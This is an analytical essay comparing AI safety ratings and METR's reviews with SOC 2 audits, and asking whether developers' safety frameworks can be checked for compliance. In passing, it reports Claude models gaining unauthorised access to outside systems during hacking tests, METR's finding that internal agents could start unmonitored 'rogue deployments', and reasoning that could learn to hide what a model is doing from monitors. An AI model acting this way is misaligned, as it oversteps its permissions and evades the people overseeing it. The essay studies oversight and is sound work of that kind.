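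On the site, Stein-Perlman explained that he weighted the criteria by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal, and that the weights and many scores were "largely judgment calls". The differences between categories are still informative. The companies scored from 0% to 70% on safety research, but none scored above 5% on preparing to protect their models and code from the world's most capable hackers.

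Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his scores predate every model released in 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses his list of companies' safety research in its AI Safety Index and adds newer publications.

A fourth method is only a proposal. In 2024 Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria in three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company is likely to follow it, which depends on things like whether the commitments are feasible and whether the responsible staff have enough authority. Assurance is whether outsiders can check either of these. The three categories match SOC 2's concerns quite well, and a grader would need to know a lot about how the company works internally to grade adherence properly.

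The paper that proposed the rubric didn't grade any developers with it. Stelling and colleagues present their study as filling the gap between proposing such rubrics and applying them, but they used their own 65 criteria, which they consider more specific. They expect that a framework that scores high on those criteria would also do well on the rubric. Nobody has tested that, and it seems doubtful for adherence, since SaferAI doesn't look at what companies do.

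### Why the rankings differ

Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both SaferAI's study and the Index. Further down, Meta and Google DeepMind change places.

| Developer | SaferAI study | Index: safety frameworks | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
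| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

AI Lab Watch scored the two companies much further apart, at 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the other two ratings also credit safety research and reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind does better. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster) and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

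Scope can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind is also ahead in the Index's frameworks domain, where the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Timing may also explain part of it, since the Institute collected evidence until June 2026 and both companies had updated their frameworks. The experts also valued different things. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and for its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks.

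Meta's lead in the SaferAI study is less than one percentage point before rounding, judging by the scores for the four groups, and a single criterion can be worth 2.3 points. Someone who cared more about safeguards than about risk analysis could put Google DeepMind ahead by changing the weights slightly.

The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI also did not come from separate investigations. The Institute had SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence, as well as AI Lab Watch's list of research, though its experts did all the grading themselves. All three ratings also depend on what companies publish, so if a company published something misleading, they could all be wrong in the same way.

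### How the ratings compare with a Type I report

A Type I report has several elements that a rating may or may not have.

| Element of a Type I report | SaferAI study | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's signed assertion | No | No, but five of nine companies answered a survey | No |
| Non-public evidence | No | Survey answers only | No |
| Proof that controls exist | No | Only for controls visible from outside | Only for controls visible from outside |
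| Judgement of design | Partial: are the expected processes described? | Partial: experts' overall opinion | Partial: one researcher's opinion |
| Professional standards | None; own published method | None; own published method and outside panel | None; own published criteria |
| Stated date | No single date | 3 June 2026 | Last updated September 2025 |
| **Classification** | **Rating of documents** | **Scorecard of documents, survey answers and outcomes** | **Scorecard of public information, now discontinued** |

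An accountant has management's signed assertion to check, but an AI safety framework mostly describes what the company will do. If a developer writes that it will appoint a senior officer to oversee the policy, it hasn't said that anyone holds the job today. A rater can praise or criticise the promise, but has no claim about the present to verify.

The Institute's survey comes closest to such an assertion. Companies answer specific questions in writing, and the Institute publishes the answers in full, so employees and journalists can spot false ones. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of their whistleblowing arrangements in the survey or other published material, although neither has published its policy. But the survey doesn't go through the framework's controls one by one, and a company can decline to answer, as four did.

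Even a complete set of survey answers would count only as inquiry, and ISAE 3402 doesn't let an auditor rely on inquiry alone. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also had to leave out some of the most important controls. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models' parameters from theft, so the Institute looks instead at how they assess the models' hacking abilities. Those assessments are worth examining, but they don't show how well a company protects the servers that store its models.

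The senior risk officer role illustrates the missing proof. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for describing such a role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was 0%. A Type I auditor at Anthropic would ask who held the job on the chosen date, read the document that appointed them, and trace a recent model through the approval process to find where the officer became involved. The auditor would also check whether the officer could see the test results before signing. A rater with only the framework can't do any of this, so a company that described the role equally well but had left it vacant would have earned the same 75%.

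Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a control exists. The Index includes indicators for whether a company pays people who find dangerous flaws in its models, whether it puts detectable watermarks on AI-generated content, and whether it has published a whistleblowing policy. A researcher can look up the policy or test the watermark. For controls like these, the Index provides something similar to one part of a Type I report, as of a specific date. But most of these controls don't determine whether a dangerous model gets released.

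Some safeguards in AI safety frameworks are like the payroll company's breach procedure, because they apply only when a model reaches a threshold that no model has reached so far. An accountant examining such a safeguard might see little that SaferAI didn't, apart from the developer's internal procedures. But the accountant would still have to establish that no model had reached the threshold, whereas a rater usually has to take the developer's word for it.

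The ratings are most useful for judging a framework's design. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess presence and not quality, but a framework that lacks an essential part has a design flaw. Nearly all twelve developers scored zero for identifying new kinds of risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. An accountant might well agree with SaferAI about a framework that has no procedure for a risk it ought to cover. So a low score is some evidence of a bad design, unless the company has better procedures that it hasn't published. A high score is much weaker evidence of a good design, because a process can be present and still not work.

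The Index's experts are free to judge quality, and their comments often concern design. They pointed out that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker and nothing linking a breached threshold to a release decision. An auditor would treat both as serious questions. But an auditor would also assess the controls for each risk, and the experts graded each company's framework as a whole. Readers can't tell from an overall C which risks the company has covered.

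The raters also judge whether a company's objectives are demanding enough, which accountants largely leave to the company. SaferAI compares developers with practice in other high-risk industries, and one of the Index's experts said that a company's definition of a dangerous capability was too narrow. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the ratings are closer to adequacy reviews than to compliance reviews, though they are incomplete as adequacy reviews. A developer with modest objectives and controls suited to them could deserve both a favourable Type I opinion and a poor rating.

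No professional body sets standards for this work. SaferAI had two researchers score first and two others check the results. It publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, which makes its scores easier for the public to check than a SOC 2 report. The Institute chose experts without conflicts of interest and publishes its evidence and method, but it keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly tells business readers not to treat the grades as certifications of how safely a model performs in use.

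Independence is a harder problem for SaferAI because it helped write G42's framework, which came third in its study with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers who suspect favouritism can check the published reasons for G42's scores. The result might simply reflect that a company advised by SaferAI is more likely to include what SaferAI looks for. But an accountant who helped a client design its controls and then gave an opinion on them would be reviewing their own work, which professional rules on independence exist partly to prevent.

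Four of the largest AI developers have let an outsider see much more than the raters have seen. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models themselves. METR studied the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. This isn't a Type I report either, because METR investigated a particular danger rather than checking a company's description of its controls.

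### Conduct and outcomes in the Index

The AI Safety Index goes further than SaferAI's study because much of its evidence concerns what companies have done. In the risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute considers only tests that companies have already run on their current flagship models. It found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship. Such a trial measures how much an AI model helps people carry out a harmful task. The finding matters for commitments like OpenAI's, whose threshold for biological risk depends on how much a model helps a novice. A company may estimate this in other ways, but someone who read only the framework wouldn't know that the most direct test was missing.

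The Index even contains some evidence about the order of events. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This would matter to an auditor, because a check that comes after employees start using a model can't protect against anything that goes wrong before the check. None of the other companies disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so they may share the weakness that OpenAI disclosed.

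In the current harms domain, the evidence includes reports of serious incidents and results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Outsiders can run benchmarks without relying on the company's account. The results show whether a model's safeguards work on those questions, which reading a framework cannot establish. The experts were still cautious, and one called the benchmarks and incidents "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

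A Type II auditor needs different evidence. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety committee to approve each new model before its release. To test whether this happened in 2026, the auditor would need a dated list of every model released that year and the committee's dated records for each. The Index has no such list and concentrates on flagship models. If a developer followed the procedure for its flagship model but skipped it for a smaller one, the Index's evidence might not reveal the omission.

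Good outcomes wouldn't show whether a control operated either. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark because its engineers trained it well, even though the committee never met. A committee can also review a model carefully and approve it, and the model can still cause harm that nobody foresaw. Incidents are a reason to investigate whether a control failed, but they don't prove that it did.

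The Index's incidents come mostly from lawsuits, news reports and occasional whistleblowers, and how many come to light depends on how much attention a company gets. This made whistleblowing hard to grade at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against employees there. An auditor could at least ask for the company's complaint records.

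The evidence doesn't cover a fixed period, either. It all comes from before 3 June 2026, but some of it concerns changes that companies made in 2024, and some concerns a model released in spring 2026. The Institute also doesn't report a company's failures as a Type II auditor would, with the number of cases examined and the number in which the control failed. Each expert decides how much the failures should affect the grade.

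Repeating the exercise every six months lets readers follow a company's progress, and the Institute keeps most of its indicators the same for that purpose. Between the winter and summer editions, for instance, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. But each edition still describes a single point in time. If a developer stopped reviewing its models in January because it was rushing to match a competitor, and started again in May, the winter and summer grades could both be accurate without reflecting the months in between.

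## What is already known about whether developers follow their frameworks?

Outsiders know of several occasions when a developer broke or bent its own safety rules, mostly because the developer published the evidence. They know much less about how often developers follow their rules, because the public record lacks the counts of cases checked and failures found that a Type II report would give. The record consists of a missing document, a few test results, companies' admissions, and outside reviews that mostly concern Anthropic.

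### xAI's missing model card and its broken limit

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do, what people shouldn't use it for, and how the company assessed its risks. Earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety testing. Fortune asked xAI whether a card existed or would appear, and got no answer.

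People outside xAI could see that the card was missing, but not whether the company had run the tests. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* describes the argument that followed. A researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, wrote that Google and OpenAI had their own problems but at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, which xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. An anonymous researcher tried Grok 4 and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". That doesn't show whether xAI tested the model, because a company can get bad results and release a model anyway.

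xAI published its first model card in August 2025, along with the final version of its framework, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) refers to a card for Grok 4. So the document did eventually appear. But a late card doesn't prove that xAI had the results before the launch, and an auditor would want dated test records to establish that. Readers of these cards also have to trust the company's own measurements. The Grok 4.20 card, for example, reports how the model responds to several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but xAI wrote the requests and used another AI model to grade the answers.

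xAI breached its August 2025 framework more clearly. In that framework, xAI said it would accept the risk of deploying a system with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. The following week, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Its model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. According to the post, xAI didn't directly acknowledge breaking its rule. Instead, xAI argued in the card that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (abilities that help with both legitimate and harmful work) than Grok 4, and that the MASK result was not a serious concern because few people would use this coding model as a general assistant.

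xAI may have been right that the release was low-risk. The same post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a model could fail the test and be fairly safe, or pass it and be dangerous. But this is an argument about whether the limit was any good. The sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models, and an auditor would probably record an exception, then ask who at xAI had decided to release the model anyway and whether they decided before the launch.

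Outsiders could detect this breach only because xAI had set a numerical limit and then published its test result. If the framework had promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", they would have had no number to compare the result with. A count of known breaches is therefore a bad way to rank developers, since it favours those with vague rules and unpublished tests.

A similar case may have followed. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the company launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a model card. The claim needs better evidence, because the site describes the writer as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote the article. A card could also have been published later, as it was for Grok 4.

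### Lapses that Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic has published more about its own lapses. On its web page about its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four, which it disclosed in October 2024 after reviewing the policy's first year:

- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks it used to test whether models can work autonomously, without updating the policy, which on one reading required an update.
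- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in scale between the model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay does look trivial, but the third lapse could matter a great deal, because testers who don't draw out a model's full capabilities may conclude that it is below a threshold it has crossed. An auditor who checked only whether and when the tests took place would miss this.

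In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the autonomy tasks, and noted that it couldn't yet predict safety margins with confidence. These changes may all have been sensible, since a company shouldn't keep a rule that makes it rush its tests or calculate something it can't. But because of them, the same conduct a year later might not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic said it learned from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. The need for better tracking makes it harder to be confident that the list of lapses was complete, and Anthropic didn't say how many requirements it had checked.

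Anthropic now has to make such disclosures regularly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's safeguards and how well they work, and discuss "noteworthy" cases since the previous report in which its practices changed or departed from what it had described, even temporarily.

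This is the closest any of these documents comes to a regular account of how a framework operated over a period. In SOC 2 terms it's still management's assertion, because Anthropic finds the deviations itself and decides which ones are noteworthy. An auditor reporting exceptions doesn't have that choice.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for readers interested in cybersecurity, highlights one of the serious disclosures in the August 2026 report, an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. Classifiers are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and the policy lists them among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively assessed that risk less favourably, though it still rated it low.

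Because automated controls behave consistently, a faulty one can keep failing in the same way for months. A Type II auditor would normally give the failure's start and end dates. It would also help to know how many requests the failure affected and whether anyone exploited it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, goes through a longer list of disclosures from the same document. His *Anthropic Risk Report* describes AI agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour. In another case, Anthropic exposed a model's written reasoning to grading pressure. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it's doing, which would make the reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

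Anthropic's disclosures show that a company with one of the highest-rated frameworks can run for months with a safeguard that isn't working properly. They don't show that Anthropic follows its policy less faithfully than other developers do. Anthropic has to look for deviations and publish the noteworthy ones, and a competitor without such a rule could have had the same failures without disclosing them.

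A company can also miss some of the records it needs to examine. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

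According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search turned up no further incidents as serious.

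These incidents are a good example of the problem auditors have with incomplete populations, though they weren't necessarily breaches of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic understandably wanted to disclose the first three quickly, and it corrected the mistake within weeks. The correction might have taken longer if the company hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

Anthropic also grades itself on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it completed a goal due by January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had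 run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. This is more informative than a bare claim of success because it includes a test and a period. Still, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and its policy describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

### What happened to the promised compliance reviews?

Under its policy, Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, had both approved a Risk Report, but wouldn't have to judge whether they were right to approve it.

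Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, already contained this promise. Its security standard went further by recommending that auditors sample the "operating effectiveness" of controls. Type II reports use the same phrase, but the recommendation applied only to security.

At least one annual review should have taken place by now. Anthropic's web page on the policy lists eight versions and a series of updates up to May 2026, including changes to how employees report breaches, but no completed outside compliance review. Anthropic says in the policy that it will commission the review, not that it will publish it, so a reviewer may have reported privately. But the public can't give Anthropic credit for a review without knowing who did it, what they examined and what they found.

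The developer G42 promised annual external audits in its framework, which it published by May 2025. Its first audit should therefore be finished, but readers would need to see the auditor's report to know what the audit found.

Outsiders can check a few of Anthropic's procedural commitments. The company published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, about six months apart, as its policy requires. Each report must also describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. METR describes the August report as covering the models as of 15 July, and the report came out on 14 August, exactly at the 30-day limit. Anthropic therefore seems to have met both requirements.

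Most of the evidence a compliance reviewer would want is inside the company. Under the policy, Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance, lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, documents each report and what the company found, and updates its board every quarter. If a breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board and "may" tell the public. An outside reviewer could learn a lot from these records, including whether managers investigated every report.

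In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic made larger changes to what a reviewer could test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. Because Anthropic hasn't committed to the recommendations, a reviewer can't find it in breach for not following them.

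*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the change by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin wrote that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker and contained nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

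Calvin didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy, but his second complaint raises a practical difficulty for a compliance review. A developer with two frameworks could be following one and not the other, so a reviewer would have to state which document and version they had used.

Version 3 also introduced outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Anthropic says it will work towards regular reviews, but the policy requires them in only two situations. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. The other is when a report both covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that readers couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

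In a mandatory review, the reviewer would see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer would address whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. None of these topics covers whether Anthropic's controls worked every time they should have. The policy also provides for a review of Anthropic's procedures, but that review might not be published.

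### METR's October 2026 review

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim with four smaller ones. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the known misalignment is unlikely to do much damage, and that Anthropic's tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably stop harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These safeguards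 include automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk. Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models well-behaved. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

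A favourable conclusion of this kind provides very little evidence that the controls work, because if a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not anyone is monitoring it. An auditor could similarly conclude that a payroll company's data was probably safe because no thief had the skill to steal it. That could be true and reassuring, but customers still wouldn't know whether the company had done its access reviews, and the conclusion would no longer hold once more capable thieves came along.

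Readers can learn more about how Anthropic's controls work in practice from the doubts about monitoring, but even these are based on limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of the Risk Report, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They saw the examples Anthropic had chosen to write up and didn't take their own sample from the monitoring records. Readers can't tell from a handful of examples what share of the models' activity the company monitored or how often staff followed up an alert, so the weaknesses could be rare, or more common than the examples suggest.

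Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it made minor wording changes and improved part of its method in response to the company's comments, but changed none of its conclusions. The review's critical tone makes it more believable that METR didn't hold back. The veto still matters, because a review that a company had vetoed would never have been published.

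The review differs from a Type II report in purpose as well as access. METR assessed how much risk the models posed at one point in time. It didn't list when each control in Anthropic's policy should have operated between February and July and test whether it did. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the review was closer to an adequacy review of one part of Anthropic's safety work than to a compliance review.

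### METR's other assessments

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then considered whether Anthropic's February 2026 report had shown that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

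METR was more favourable about the same topic in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls "their early warning threshold". A developer and a well-informed outsider can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold in the framework. This matters a lot for compliance, because the threshold often determines which controls the developer has to use.

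METR had much better access for this review than in October. Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data, as part of a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with all the evidence, both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

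Of these assessments, only METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies over a stated period. It assesses possible rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

| Assessment | Subject | Access | Date or period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, and other material | Summer 2025 |
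| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Report versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 |
| METR, on the February 2026 report | Automated research | Additional non-public material | February 2026 |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Rogue deployments at four companies | Internal models and non-public information | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal Risk Report only | Models as of July 2026 |
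| METR, November 2026 | Automated research | Private Risk Report and extensive non-public data | Models as of 15 July 2026 |

A four-week window is shorter than even the three months covered by ATPI's SOC 2 report, and a control that runs once a quarter might not operate at all in that time. This mattered less for METR, which wanted to know what AI agents inside the companies could do, than it would for someone testing controls. The format is still promising. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company looks much better for misalignment risk than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The same is true of compliance, since a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

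Anthropic has begun giving outsiders the kind of access that a test of its controls would require. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) describes evaluators who would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They could follow decisions as staff make them and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

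Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company has started giving a METR team this access. METR had agreed to do its October review before that announcement, so the review doesn't show what the new arrangement can achieve. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but even with better access, these won't be compliance reviews unless someone asks METR to test the commitments.

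### The developers' own SOC 2 reports

Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already offer SOC 2 Type II reports to business customers who want to know whether their data will be safe. For the controls they cover, these reports provide the kind of evidence that is missing for safety frameworks.

SOC 2's five trust services categories all concern the service and the information it handles. None of them requires an auditor to consider whether the developer tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, or whether an executive ignored the results. A developer might still deserve an unqualified opinion if its chatbot gave a terrorist useful advice but kept the conversation confidential.

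SOC 2 reports and AI safety frameworks overlap most in security. In its October 2024 plans for stronger safeguards, Anthropic said that staff who wanted access to a model's weights (its parameters) would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval, and that the access would be temporary. An accountant could test this much as they would test the payroll company's account closures, by sampling the year's requests and looking for the approvals. But a SOC 2 report describes the system that serves customers, and it might leave out the research computers that hold a new model for its first months. Customers who receive the report can check whether it covers those computers, but the public can't.

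## What must a safety framework contain before its operation can be tested?

Before anyone can test a safety framework's operation, its commitments must be precise enough that two competent reviewers with the same evidence would usually agree on whether they were met. For example, an auditor can test a rule that a second employee must approve each request for a model's weights, because every request either has an approval on file or doesn't. Few commitments in AI safety frameworks are that definite. If a commitment is too vague to test, someone has to write more precise controls for it first.

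### Suitable criteria

Accountants use the word "criteria" for the benchmarks against which they judge a company. The AICPA's attestation standards, which also govern SOC 2, allow an auditor to accept an examination only if the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are:

- relevant, meaning that they bear on what readers want to know (the size of a safety team, for example, doesn't show whether it tested a model before release);
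- objective, meaning free from bias, which rules out letting a company choose after the results arrive which tests count;
- measurable, meaning that they allow reasonably consistent judgements, with or without numbers;
- complete, meaning that they leave out nothing likely to affect readers' decisions, such as the use of a dangerous model inside the company.

SOC 2 auditors can rely on the AICPA's criteria, but in a compliance review the framework itself is the standard, so the review can't be more precise than the framework's wording.

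Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to achieve that precision. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the company referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again, because people had asked whether a model would cross it if overall progress stayed constant but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it would not, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

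Other thresholds could be made more measurable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the "High" level for hacking by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but the framework doesn't define "reasonably". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a comparable threshold that a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Reviewers could check whether a model had reached that threshold, though they might still disagree about which challenges to use.

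METR's template also sets a threshold for biological weapons without using a number. It names three models whose developers had already taken precautions in case the models were dangerous. A new model that does about as well as these on the relevant benchmarks counts as having reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

### "May" and "as appropriate"

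Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, but it is less clear which version of OpenAI's framework is current. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify a new model in *Path to Astra*. A reviewer would have to establish when any replacement took effect and test earlier conduct against version 2.

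Both documents contain commitments that a reviewer would struggle to test.

| Document | Wording | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Either choice complies |
| OpenAI, version 2 | If OpenAI deems deeper testing warranted, it will use outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | A breach only if OpenAI decided that testing was warranted, could have arranged it, and didn't |
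| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" | No basis for deciding how much outside testing is enough |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company will "usually" seek outside feedback on its Risk Reports | Testable only after several reports |

"May" permits the company to act without requiring it to. An auditor who tested such a commitment would never find an exception, and readers could mistake this for evidence of good conduct. OpenAI could release ten models without any outside evaluation and still keep the commitment in the second row, if nobody there had decided that deeper testing was warranted.

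"As appropriate" causes a different problem, because it implies a standard without stating one. If Anthropic ran every evaluation itself, one reviewer might consider that inappropriate and another might accept it, and neither would have a sound basis for their opinion. Homewood and colleagues say that a reviewer in that position might have to report that the evidence is insufficient to determine compliance. They also warn that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking. It would be more useful to leave such commitments out of the tests and list them in the report, so readers can see how much of the framework the opinion doesn't cover.

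Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for significant actions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. California's law may encourage such wording. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation, so a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will".

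Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditions. Their example is Anthropic's earlier statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company could instead say what would trigger the consultation, such as a test score within a certain distance of a threshold.

### Three ways to assess compliance

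Homewood and colleagues describe three methods a reviewer could use.

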